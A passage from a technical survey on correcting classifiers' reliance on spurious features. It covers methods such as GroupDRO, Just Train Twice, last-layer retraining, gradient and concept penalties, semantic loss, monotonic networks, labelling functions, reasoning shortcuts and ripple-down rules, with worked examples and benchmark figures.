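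while GroupDRO minimises the largest group loss,

max{*R*₁(*f*), *R*₂(*f*), …, *Rₘ*(*f*)}

On the cow data, the background rule's largest group error is 100% and the shape rule's is 5%, so GroupDRO favours the shape rule however few cows stand on sand. Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step, it takes an example from one group, raises that group's weight according to the loss on the example, rescales the weights to sum to one, and updates the network in proportion to the group's weight. Groups with high losses therefore have a growing effect on the updates until their losses fall.

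GroupDRO's adjustable weights helped on a sentence-pair task in which words such as "never" are correlated with the class "contradiction". GroupDRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 77.7%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 64.8% for fixed weights set to the inverse of each group's size. On Waterbirds, the fixed weights did nearly as well as GroupDRO, with 88.0% against 91.4%.

Changing the objective may achieve little if the network can memorise its training data, because the loss is then close to zero on every group, which satisfies both objectives. With standard settings, ordinary training and GroupDRO both classified all the Waterbirds training images correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. On test images, worst-group accuracy was 60.0% for ordinary training and 76.9% for GroupDRO. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs used to train classifiers to recognise blond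 hair, with gender as the spurious feature, both methods had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%.

Sagawa and colleagues then prevented memorisation with a much stronger penalty on large weights. GroupDRO rose to 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA, while ordinary training with the same penalty fell to 21.3% and 37.8%. Stopping training early had a similar effect. A developer who reweights the ten unusual cow and camel photographs but trains until every answer is right may therefore gain little.

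### Just Train Twice

GroupDRO requires a group label for every training example, so someone would have to record the background of every photograph. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a first network's mistakes instead:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way, but stop early, so that it learns the common pattern without memorising the exceptions.
2. Collect the training examples that it gets wrong. These form the error set.
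3. Train a second network from the start, counting each example in the error set λ times and every other example once.
4. Choose λ and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on a small validation set that does have group labels.

The second network therefore minimises λ × (total loss on the error set) + (total loss on the other examples). On Waterbirds, the error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, although they made up only 19.1% of it. Many of the other examples in the error set were waterbirds on water, which the first network also tended to miss, probably because waterbirds are rare in the data. Without them, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing each example in the error set with another from the same group barely changed the accuracy, at 86.0%, so the result depended on the mix of groups rather than the particular photographs.

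Much depends on the last step. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy dropped to 62.5%, below the 72.6% from ordinary training. A validation set of only 119 images still gave 86.9%, but halving that number lowered the result to 76.0%. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) used validation sets with only two examples per minority group and got erratic results from GroupDRO and other corrections, most likely because two examples are too few to choose between models. So with Just Train Twice, the developer doesn't have to label the backgrounds in the training set, but someone still has to know that backgrounds matter.

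### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a network computes a weighted sum of the features from the earlier layers. If the earlier layers already detect the shape of the animal, correcting those weights may be enough. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by testing networks on images of birds on a plain grey background. A network trained on data with the usual 95% link had a worst-group accuracy of 93.7% on the grey images, compared with 73.8% on ordinary ones. Even a network trained without any birds on the wrong background scored 94% on the grey images, compared with 38.4% on ordinary ones. Both networks had learned to recognise the birds, but gave the background too much weight.

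The correction, which Kirichenko and colleagues call deep feature reweighting, has four steps:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on all the data.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Put together a small set of examples with equal numbers from every group.
4. Train a new last layer on this set, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Retraining the last layer on 1.2 million images took minutes on a single graphics processor once the features had been computed.

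Retraining only the last layer can't work if the earlier layers never learned the right feature. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) trained a small network from scratch to tell cats from dogs in images with four planted spurious features. Retraining the last layer reached a worst-group accuracy of only 19.0%, against 71.3% for retraining the whole network on edited images. A network may also compute a useful feature and then lose it before the last layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) therefore train the new classifier on features from every layer, and they report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

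### How the corrections compare

Waterbirds has only one planted spurious feature. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a data set with two. Each image shows a car next to an object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, in a city or country scene. The classifier has to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background and the object each match the car in 95% of training images, independently, so both match in 90.25% of images and neither in 0.25%.

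Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, ran the main corrections on both data sets as baselines for Evidence Reset, their method of changing a network's internal activity. The figures below are averages over a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. The group-label column follows the classification in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026).

| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds: average | Waterbirds: worst group | UrbanCars: average | UrbanCars: worst group |
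|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 96.8% | 75.8% | 94.7% | 47.7% |
| GroupDRO | Training and validation | 95.0% | 91.0% | 92.8% | 68.9% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation only | 95.5% | 88.2% | 93.5% | 65.0% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation only | 96.1% | 89.8% | 94.1% | 66.2% |

Just Train Twice and last-layer retraining achieved most of GroupDRO's improvement with far fewer labels. All three methods also caused errors elsewhere. On Waterbirds images where the background matches the bird, accuracy fell from 98.1% to 95.8% with GroupDRO and to 97.0% with last-layer retraining.

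The ranking of the methods in the table is less certain than it looks. Alavi ran them with a ResNet-50 alone and got a worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars of 20.0% for ordinary training, 80.5% for GroupDRO and 86.9% for last-layer retraining. It was also ahead on Waterbirds, with 92.2% against 86.3%. Both studies found that every correction beat ordinary training, but a difference of a few points between two corrections could easily come from the choice of network or the rule for stopping training.

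### When one correction strengthens another spurious rule

Li and colleagues made UrbanCars to test what happens when a developer knows about only one of two spurious features. They measured how far accuracy fell below its level on the ordinary mix of images when the background, the object or both did not match the car.

| Training | Fall when only the background mismatches | Fall when only the object mismatches | Fall when both mismatch |
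|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.6 points | 11.3 points | 68.5 points |
| GroupDRO, background labels only | 4.2 points | 26.9 points | 56.5 points |
| GroupDRO, object labels only | 31.4 points | 0.5 points | 54.9 points |
| GroupDRO, both sets of labels | 10.9 points | 3.6 points | 16.4 points |

GroupDRO, given only background labels, made the classifier rely less on the background and more on the object. Li and colleagues compare this to the arcade game Whac-A-Mole, where hitting one mole makes another pop up.

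Corrections that don't use group labels in training had the same problem. In ordinary training on UrbanCars, the network learns to use the background first and the object a little later. When Li and colleagues stopped the first network in Just Train Twice after one pass through the data, its errors mostly exposed the background rule, and the second network corrected that rule but relied more on the object. Stopping the first network after two passes corrected the object rule instead, and the second network relied more on the background.

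General-purpose changes to the training images can also make the problem worse, though *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) lists them among the common data-side remedies. One of them, CutMix, pastes a patch of one training image into another. It nearly tripled the drop in accuracy on images with mismatched backgrounds.

Alavi explains the effect with a simplified model in which each feature contributes a fixed amount of evidence. The classifier is right if the evidence for the true class outweighs the evidence against it. Suppose shape is worth 3 units, background 4, and a fence 2. Fences usually go with cows, so a fence counts towards "cow" and its absence counts against. A cow on sand behind a fence scores 3 − 4 + 2 = 1, so the classifier gets it right. If the developer removes only the fence rule, the score becomes 3 − 4 = −1, and the classifier gets it wrong because the fence no longer offsets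 the sand. The score for a cow on sand without a fence rises from 3 − 4 − 2 = −3 to −1, so the worst case has improved even though another group has got worse.

In this model, correcting more features never lowers worst-group accuracy, but the developer does not have to correct all of them. Removing the background rule alone leaves every cow with a score of at least 3 − 2 = 1, so it makes sense to start with the strongest spurious feature. Alavi found the same pattern in a version of Waterbirds with an added watermark as a second spurious feature. Correcting only the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, although accuracy on images where only the watermark mismatched fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Correcting both features raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

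Researchers have since made progress in cases where they can name every spurious feature and change it in the images. Li and colleagues proposed the Last Layer Ensemble, which trains a separate last layer for each kind of change, such as swapped backgrounds or swapped objects, and a further classifier that sets the weight of each layer for a given image. With this method, the three falls in accuracy on UrbanCars shrank to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. In Wang and Lu's tests, its worst-group accuracy was 72.1%, above GroupDRO's 68.9%.

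Alavi instead retrains the whole network on counterfactual images, with a penalty for changing its prediction when only the background or the object changes. Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars reached 94.1% with exact swaps, which are possible only because the benchmark's images are assembled from separate parts. It was 72.0% when an image generator made the edits, many of which left the spurious feature unchanged.

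Edits that damage the animal but keep its label are more harmful. In the watermark experiment with only the background corrected, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when 5% of the edits had this fault. That error rate is realistic, since a human reviewer found a similar one among UNMASK's accepted rewrites.

### The case for and against correcting through data

A developer who adds photographs of cows on sand doesn't need to know whether the classifier was relying on the sand, the bright light or the water behind it, because any rule that gets those photographs wrong will fit the training data less well. The people who label the photographs only need to recognise a cow. The same procedure works on very different data. Liu and colleagues used Just Train Twice on birds, faces, sentence pairs and online comments, and worst-group accuracy rose by 16.2 points on average.

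The groups don't have to be exactly right either. In one test on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues ran GroupDRO with labels for lipstick instead of gender, along with four irrelevant attributes. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% with ordinary training.

Still, the strongest results depend on group labels, at least in the validation set, and a person who labels backgrounds has already named the background as the suspected feature. With data-based methods, that person doesn't have to say how the classifier should use it.

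Rare cases are a harder problem because each spurious feature multiplies the number of groups. In Alavi's cat and dog experiment, each of the four planted features matched the label 95% of the time. The expected number of images in which all four pointed to the wrong class was only 0.05 among 8,000 training images, so there were probably none to reweight. Worst-group accuracy was 34.4% with GroupDRO, 43.6% with last-layer retraining and 0.2% with Just Train Twice. Having enough examples in each group does not guarantee success either. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation*, last-layer retraining did much worse on coloured digits when the mix of images within a group changed between training and testing.

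Finally, retraining produces new weights and new scores but doesn't show which rule has changed. A developer who had labelled only the backgrounds in UrbanCars would have seen the fall in accuracy on mismatched backgrounds shrink from 14.6 to 4.2 points. Without labels for the objects, the developer could not have told from that figure that the classifier now relied more on the objects.

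## Building prior knowledge into training

When a developer adds background labels to UrbanCars, the training procedure must still infer that the classifier should ignore the background. The developer can also state such a requirement directly by marking features as irrelevant, writing a logical formula about the outputs, restricting the direction in which an output may change, or writing small programs that assign labels. In *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) sort these methods partly by whether they apply the user's statement through an extra term in the loss, through the data, or as a hard constraint. Only a hard constraint guarantees that the trained classifier satisfies the statement.

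### Penalising reliance on a marked feature

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, turned the simplest kind of attribution map, the gradient, into a training signal. Besides the labels, the user supplies a mask *A*, in which *A*ₙⱼ is 1 if feature *j* should be irrelevant to example *n* and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

−Σₙ Σₖ *y*ₙₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (*A*ₙⱼ × ∂/∂*x*ₙⱼ Σₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

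The first term is the ordinary loss, where *y*ₙₖ is 1 for the right class *k* and *ŷ*ₙₖ is the predicted probability. The second grows when a small change in a marked feature would change the log probabilities. The third is the usual penalty on large weights θ.

A linear version of the cow classifier shows what the second term does. Let *s* be +1 if the animal is shaped like a cow and −1 if it is shaped like a camel, and let *b* be +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The classifier computes the score *vs* + *wb* and converts it into a probability *p* of "cow". With two classes, the sum of the log probabilities is log *p* + log(1 − *p*), and its derivative with respect to *b* is (1 − 2*p*)*w*. If the user marks the background as irrelevant, each photograph therefore adds

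λ₁(1 − 2*p*)²*w*²

to the loss, and training can reduce this by shrinking *w*, the weight on the background.

In the 200 photographs, shape and background each predict the label correctly 95% of the time, so ordinary training gives each a weight of log 19, or about 2.94. A clearly visible cow on sand gets a score of 2.94 − 2.94 = 0 and a probability of 0.5. As λ₁ increases, the background weight *w* approaches zero while the shape weight *v* stays near 2.94, and the cow's probability rises to 0.95. The penalty comes almost entirely from the ordinary photographs. For a cow on grass, *p* is 0.997 before the correction and the factor (1 − 2*p*)² is 0.99, but for the cow on sand the factor is zero. So this method, unlike reweighting, could work even if the developer had no photographs of cows on sand.

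Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network classified 99.6% of training images correctly but only 55% of test images. Marking the squares as irrelevant raised test accuracy to about the 96% that the same network reached on digits without squares.

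Choosing λ₁ is hard because validation images usually contain the same misleading feature, so validation accuracy may be highest with no penalty. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal. If λ₁ is much too high, the network does no better than guessing. For users who can't supply a mask, they suggest training a network, marking the features it relied on most, training another that avoids them, and asking an expert to choose between the two. On the digits, one repetition was enough to restore normal accuracy, although some later networks went back to using the squares.

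### The skin-lesion experiment

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, applied the idea to a spurious feature that was already in the data. They used 21,654 photographs of skin lesions from a public archive, of which 2,282 showed malignant lesions. About half the benign photographs contained a coloured patch and none of the malignant ones did, so a network can learn to treat a patch as a sign that a lesion is benign. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) traces the patches to a study of moles in children, in which researchers placed patches next to healthy moles.

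Rieger and colleagues located the patches with a program that looked for regions unlike typical Caucasian skin in colour, so no one had to outline them by hand. Their penalty, contextual decomposition explanation penalisation (CDEP), doesn't use gradients. It splits the network's output into β, the part due to a chosen group of pixels, and a remainder, then adds

λ Σ |β − target|

to the loss, with a target of zero for every patch. They trained the last layers of VGG16 with and without this penalty, and also with the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues. In the results below, AUC is the chance that the network ranks a random malignant lesion as more suspicious than a random benign one, and F1 combines the share of malignant lesions found with the share of alarms that were correct.

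| Training | AUC, images without patches | F1, images without patches | AUC, all images | F1, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary, leaving out images with patches | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

CDEP did best, but leaving out the images with patches did nearly as well. The gradient penalty was worse than no penalty, though memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to train with small batches and prevented a wide search for good settings. More importantly, neither test set contained a malignant lesion with a patch, the case where the shortcut would be dangerous. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior* later created such cases by blending patches into melanoma photographs.

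*Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) raises two objections to the whole approach. A network that avoids the wrong reasons has not necessarily learned the right ones, and if the developer already knows which feature is spurious, removing it from the data may be simpler and more effective. The skin-lesion results fit the second objection. Removal works less well when the feature appears in every image, as a background does.

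### Better penalties and better masks

Gradients may also be a poor signal because they describe the output only at one point. A network could respond to the background in a step, with no slope at the exact green of the pasture or the exact yellow of the sand, but a sharp change between them. It would satisfy the penalty and still use the background. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, therefore penalise the largest gradient near each example:

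λ × max ‖*m* ⊙ ∇*f*(*x* + *m* ⊙ ξ)‖, over all changes ξ smaller than ε

Here *m* marks the irrelevant features and ⊙ multiplies feature by feature, so only irrelevant features change. Finding the exact maximum is intractable for large networks, so Ghitu and colleagues approximate it by random sampling, gradient-based search or computing an upper bound. Their method made 20% fewer test errors than the best earlier methods and needed masks for only a fifth of the training examples.

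They also found that the quality of the masks mattered more than the number. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) has similar evidence. When human-drawn masks replaced automatic ones, accuracy on two unfamiliar sets of photographs rose from 39.0% to 45.4% and from 46.6% to 56.8%. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) instead trains a second component to find the relevant regions. Its classifier, trained on one photograph collection, reached 96.6% on another, compared with 91.9% for the best alternative.

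A mask of pixels can't describe every feature, however. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, penalise reliance on a concept inside the network. They minimise

*R*(θ) + λ E[ν(*z*, *v*)²]

where *R* is the ordinary risk, *z* is the activity in a chosen layer, *v* is the direction in that activity that represents the concept, and ν measures how strongly the output depends on it. The user has to supply examples or a detector from which to estimate *v*. The network may continue to represent the background as long as its output doesn't depend on it. On a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird in training, Fel and colleagues report ceiling worst-group accuracy. Data without any mismatched birds could not have separated the two rules, so the extra statement must have done so. But they point out that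 a penalty of finite strength need not enforce its rule exactly.

### Turning a logical formula into a loss

Some knowledge concerns the outputs rather than the inputs. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, let the user write a formula α, such as "exactly one class is true", and penalise the network according to how improbable it makes the formula. If the network gives output *i* the probability *p*ᵢ, the semantic loss is

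−log Σ (product of *p*ᵢ for outputs that are true and 1 − *p*ᵢ for outputs that are false)

up to a constant factor. The sum covers every combination of true and false outputs that satisfies α.

Suppose an animal classifier has separate outputs for cow, camel and horse, and gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. Three combinations satisfy "exactly one class":

- cow only: 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504
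- camel only: 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.054
- horse only: 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.014

They add up to 0.572, so the loss is −log 0.572, or about 0.56. With probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the loss would be only 0.04. Training multiplies this loss by a chosen weight and adds it to the ordinary loss. In the example, the added loss raises the probability of "cow" and lowers the other two even if the animal is not a cow, because the formula doesn't specify which class is right.

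Semantic loss is useful when labels are scarce because it also applies to unlabelled images. Xu and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits with only 100 labels and left the other training images unlabelled. The network reached 78.5% accuracy using the labelled images alone and 98.4% when it also used the unlabelled images through semantic loss. A simpler penalty on uncertain predictions reached 96.3%, so much of the gain came from encouraging confident predictions in general. When every image had a label, semantic loss made almost no difference.

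In more recent tests, the effect also depended on the task. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026), semantic loss changed the average F1 by at most 0.02, but raised F1 on sudoku by 0.11 to 0.15. Sudoku's rules exclude nearly every way of filling the grid.

To guarantee that the output satisfies the formula, the developer can build the formula into the prediction step instead. A probabilistic constraint layer sets the probability of every forbidden combination to zero and rescales the rest. In the animal example, it divides the three allowed values by their sum, 0.572, which gives 0.88 for cow, 0.09 for camel and 0.02 for horse. The classifier can then never output two animals or none. *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (2026) compares constraint layers with a repair step that replaces any forbidden output with an allowed one. Such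 guarantees can require a lot of computation. One of the layers requires formulas in a particular format, and the researchers used it in only some of their experiments because the conversion can take impractically long.

### Fixing the direction of an effect

A monotonic classifier never lowers its score when a chosen input rises and the others stay the same. If *x*′ is at least as large as *x* in that input and equal to it elsewhere, then *f*(*x*′) ≥ *f*(*x*). The user chooses the inputs and a direction for each. For example, the user can require that more missed payments never reduce the estimated risk of default.

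Ross and colleagues recall a medical case where such a rule would have helped. A model of hospital readmission after pneumonia learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk, because the patients with asthma in the data had received better care. Asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous. A monotonicity rule would prevent the model from treating asthma as protective, but it would not supply the missing information about how dangerous asthma is. A model trained on the same data under the rule would probably give asthma no effect.

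Developers can guarantee the direction through the design of the network. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) describes a network in which each unit computes

φ(*w*₁²*x*₁ + *w*₂²*x*₂ + … + *b*)

where φ is a function that never decreases. Training may make *w*₁ negative, but its square can't be. A weight of −0.5 becomes 0.25, so raising *x*₁ by 2 raises the sum by 0.5, and φ can't turn this into a fall. If every later layer follows the same pattern, the final output can't fall either, and this holds for every possible input, including those unlike the training data.

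Often only some inputs should affect the output in a fixed direction. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) gives a recipe in which the user assigns each input +1, −1 or 0. In the first layer, the weights on an input are non-negative if it is assigned +1, non-positive if −1 and unconstrained if 0. All later layers have non-negative weights.

The recipe also needs suitable functions φ. The usual choices curve upwards, and adding or nesting them with non-negative weights produces only more upward curves, so the estimated risk could never level off as missed payments accumulate. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) proves that a network can approximate any monotonic function if its layers alternate between functions that flatten out on the left and functions that flatten out on the right. Four layers with non-positive weights and the common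 ReLU are also enough.

*Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) traces the use of non-negative weights to enforce monotonicity to 1993, and penalties for violating it to the same decade. In *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020) kept the ordinary network design. They searched for pairs of inputs that violated monotonicity, added them to training, and enforced monotonicity again at prediction time.

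A monotonicity constraint need not reduce accuracy much. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) tested such constraints on several credit data sets with gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, and found modest losses in accuracy that were often negligible on large data sets. Those results apply to well-chosen constraints. If the true effect of an input rises and then falls, a monotonic model will get part of it wrong.

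### Labelling by program

Labelling functions add prior knowledge through the training labels. *Data Programming* (2016) defines them as small programs that each label some of the data. Users may write several that overlap and disagree. In the spam example of *The Lean Data Scientist* (2022), one function returns "spam" if an email asks for a money transfer, and another returns "not spam" if the sender is in the user's contact list. A function can also return no label.

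A label model then combines the votes. Suppose spam and other mail are equally common and the functions make their errors independently. If a function with accuracy *a* votes "spam", it multiplies the odds of spam by *a*/(1 − *a*), and if it votes "not spam", it divides them by the same amount. Now let a function with accuracy 0.9 vote "spam" while two with accuracies of 0.7 and 0.6 vote "not spam". The odds are

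(0.9/0.1) × (0.3/0.7) × (0.4/0.6) = 9/3.5 ≈ 2.57

so the probability of spam is 2.57/3.57, or 0.72. A simple majority vote would have labelled the email "not spam".

Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017), in *Snorkel*, built a widely used system that estimates the accuracies without any true labels. This is possible because accurate functions agree with each other more often. Let *c* = 2*a* − 1, which is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for a perfect function. For two functions with independent errors, the agreement rate minus the disagreement rate equals the product of their *c* values. The three spam functions have *c* values of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, so the differences are 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. Someone who sees only these three numbers can compute

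*c*₁ = √(0.32 × 0.16 / 0.08) = 0.8

and recover the first function's accuracy of 0.9. The calculation assumes that the functions do better than chance, since three functions that were wrong equally often would agree just as much.

Correlated errors are a bigger problem. If a user adds two near-copies of the function with accuracy 0.7, and the label model counts them as separate evidence, the odds fall to 0.47 and the probability of spam to 0.32. The label changes even though nobody has learned anything new about the email. *Data Programming* lets users declare which functions depend on each other. *SALUS* (2026), a system that looks for errors in database-query benchmarks, measured the dependence instead. Functions that drew on different kinds of evidence had an average correlation of only 0.081, and dropping one kind of evidence lowered F1 by up to 0.044. *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision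 with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* (2025) calculates a range for each probability, so developers can see which labels are too uncertain to use.

The final step trains an ordinary classifier on the probabilistic labels. As *The Word is Mightier than the Label* (2021) explains, the loss reflects the label model's confidence. For the email above, the loss would be 0.72 times the loss for "spam" plus 0.28 times the loss for "not spam". The classifier can learn from words that no function mentions and classify emails on which every function abstains.

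In a user study by Ratner and colleagues, experts built models 2.8 times faster by writing labelling functions than by labelling data by hand, and predictive performance was 45.5% higher on average than after seven hours of hand labelling. Users no longer need programming skills to write the functions. *ScriptoriumWS* (2025) has language models write the code, and *DALL* (2026) lets users and language models fill in a structured specification.

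Labelling functions help with debugging because a developer can correct one function and relabel the whole data set. A mistake in a function can affect just as many labels. If someone labelled animal photographs with the function "if the caption mentions a pasture, then cow", the labels themselves would depend on a spurious feature, and giving the rare cases more weight would not remove that dependence.

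### What is guaranteed and what is only encouraged

| Statement | What the user supplies | Does it hold for every input? |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on a marked feature | A mask or a concept to ignore | No |
| Semantic loss | A formula about the outputs | No |
| Constraint layer or repair step | A formula about the outputs | Yes |
| Penalty for breaking monotonicity | Inputs and their directions | No |
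| Monotonic network design | Inputs and their directions | Yes |
| Labelling functions | Programs that vote on labels | No |

A network with zero penalty on its training data may still break the rule on new inputs, so developers who use a penalty have to measure how often the classifier obeys the rule. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) notes that accuracy doesn't measure this, because it compares predictions only with the right answers, and that current benchmarks don't report compliance alongside accuracy.

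A penalty can be preferable to a hard constraint when the prior knowledge may be wrong. Ross and colleagues chose a penalty partly because human masks may be imprecise, and the labels can still outweigh a mistaken mask. A hard constraint enforces a mistaken rule on every input. Even enforcing a correct rule guarantees only a relationship between symbols, such as "pedestrian" and "stop", so the network's output for "pedestrian" may still have nothing to do with pedestrians.

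### Reasoning shortcuts

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, systematically analysed reasoning shortcuts, in which a network gives the right labels and obeys the stated rule but uses the wrong concepts. These shortcuts can arise whenever people label the final answers but not the intermediate concepts.

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, illustrate it with sums of handwritten digits. A network reads each of two digits, and a fixed program adds the results. The training labels give only the sums, and there are just two examples:

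- a 4 and a 5, with the sum 9
- a 3 and a 2, with the sum 5

The network could learn to read all four digits correctly, but it could also read 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6. The program would then compute 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5, and both answers would be right. The error would appear only with a new pair, such as 4 and 2, which the network would read as 3 and 4, so the program would output 7 instead of 6. If each digit can be read as anything from 0 to 9, ten pairs of readings add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 combinations fit the data and 59 of them are wrong.

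More data doesn't always prevent shortcuts. Suppose a driving system has the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". A network that confuses the two concepts still stops whenever it should, so even training data with every combination of pedestrians and lights may not correct it. Marconato and colleagues imagine reusing this network in an ambulance, with a new rule that allows it to cross red lights in an emergency. The ambulance would then drive on when there were pedestrians in the road. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes an even simpler shortcut, in which a network can satisfy any rule of the form "if P, then Q" by never predicting P.

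Label accuracy can't reveal these shortcuts because the networks still get the labels right, but developers can look for them before training. Marconato and colleagues describe a tool that estimates how many shortcuts a task allows. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules and shows why checking only swaps between two concepts may miss them. Even if every such swap breaks a rule, it may still be possible to rotate three or more concepts without breaking one.

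### Remedies for reasoning shortcuts

In the digit example, adding two well-chosen sums to the data removes every shortcut. If the network also has to get 5 + 5 = 10 right, it must read 5 as 5, and then 4 + 5 = 9 determines how it reads 4. Adding 5 + 3 = 8 determines how it reads 3, and therefore 2.

Another remedy is to train the network on a second task that uses the same concepts. Marconato and colleagues propose adding the product of the two digits. This eliminates all but three of the 59 wrong readings, though they state that it eliminates all of them. A network that swaps 4 with 5 still gets both the sum of 9 and the product of 20. Swapping 2 with 3, or making both swaps, also leaves the sums and products unchanged. A third label for whether the first digit is larger would eliminate these three readings.

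Changing the rules can also help. For example, a driving system could include the rule that a light is never red and green at once. If the data show pedestrians together with green lights, this rule would make it harder for the system to confuse red lights with pedestrians. However, some tasks, such as addition, have rules that can't usefully be changed.

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts, but this takes a lot of work, and in the worst case people would have to label every combination. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025), which shares its title with the paper by Ross and colleagues, reduces the work by using prototypes. People label a few examples of each concept, and the network assigns a new input to the concept whose examples are most similar to it in the network's internal representation. If the concepts form separate clusters, this rules out as many shortcuts as labelling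 the concepts in all the training data.

Methods that need no extra labels are less reliable. One requires the network to reconstruct the input from its concepts, which prevents it from mapping two different digits to the same number. But the shortcut above gives each digit a different number, so the network can still reconstruct the input. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) found the same failure in a task with three binary digits and proved that labels alone can't in general identify the right concepts.

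If some shortcuts remain, the developer can still find out which concepts they affect. Marconato and colleagues describe a method called bears, which trains five to ten networks to fit the same labels using concepts that differ as much as possible from one network to another. The networks will agree on a concept, such as green lights, if the rules and data allow only one reading of it. They will disagree on concepts that have several possible readings, such as pedestrians and red lights. People can then label only the concepts the networks disagree on. But on a benchmark of real driving scenes, neither concept labels nor prototypes have eliminated every shortcut.

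## Editing a model whose rules can be read

A rule that a developer states during training can become attached to the wrong concepts, as with the ambulance that confuses pedestrians with red lights. Some classifiers avoid part of this problem because they compute their answers from the same text or curve that a person reads. If such a classifier contains the line "if sand, then camel", deleting the line removes the rule without retraining, but it is hard to do this without breaking something else.

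### Ripple-down rules

The builders of early rule systems could add a rule without changing the others, but *A trade-off between domain knowledge and problem-solving method* notes that new rules "invariably affected the prior performance of the system". The computer scientists Compton and Jansen faced this problem with Garvan ES1, a program that added clinical comments to patients' biochemistry reports. They also observed that experts justify a conclusion by pointing to features of the case in front of them, rather than really explaining how they reached it. Compton and Jansen therefore designed ripple-down rules, a method that asks experts only for such justifications.

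Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, explains the method with an example about classifying animals. The rules form a tree, and each rule has one branch for when its condition holds and another for when it doesn't. The program starts from a default rule that always applies, follows the branches until they end, and returns the conclusion of the last rule whose condition held. Suppose an expert has written two rules, "if it croaks, frog" and "otherwise, if it has black spots, leopard". With each rule, the program stores the case that prompted the expert to write it, called the cornerstone case. The stored frog croaks and breeds in water, and the stored leopard has black spots, growls and suckles its young.

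The next three animals each require a correction:

1. A toad croaks, breeds in water, and has short back legs and black spots. The program answers "frog". The expert enters the right answer and picks a feature that the toad has and the stored frog lacks. Breeding in water won't do, but short back legs will. The program attaches "if it has short back legs, toad" to the frog rule as an exception.
2. A tiger growls and has stripes. Only the default rule applies, so the expert adds "if it has stripes, tiger" at the end of the main chain.
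3. A panther has black spots and a black coat. The program answers "leopard", and the expert adds "if it is black, panther" as an exception to the leopard rule.

The tree now reads:

- If it croaks, frog
  - except if it has short back legs, toad
- Otherwise, if it has black spots, leopard
  - except if it is black, panther
- Otherwise, if it has stripes, tiger

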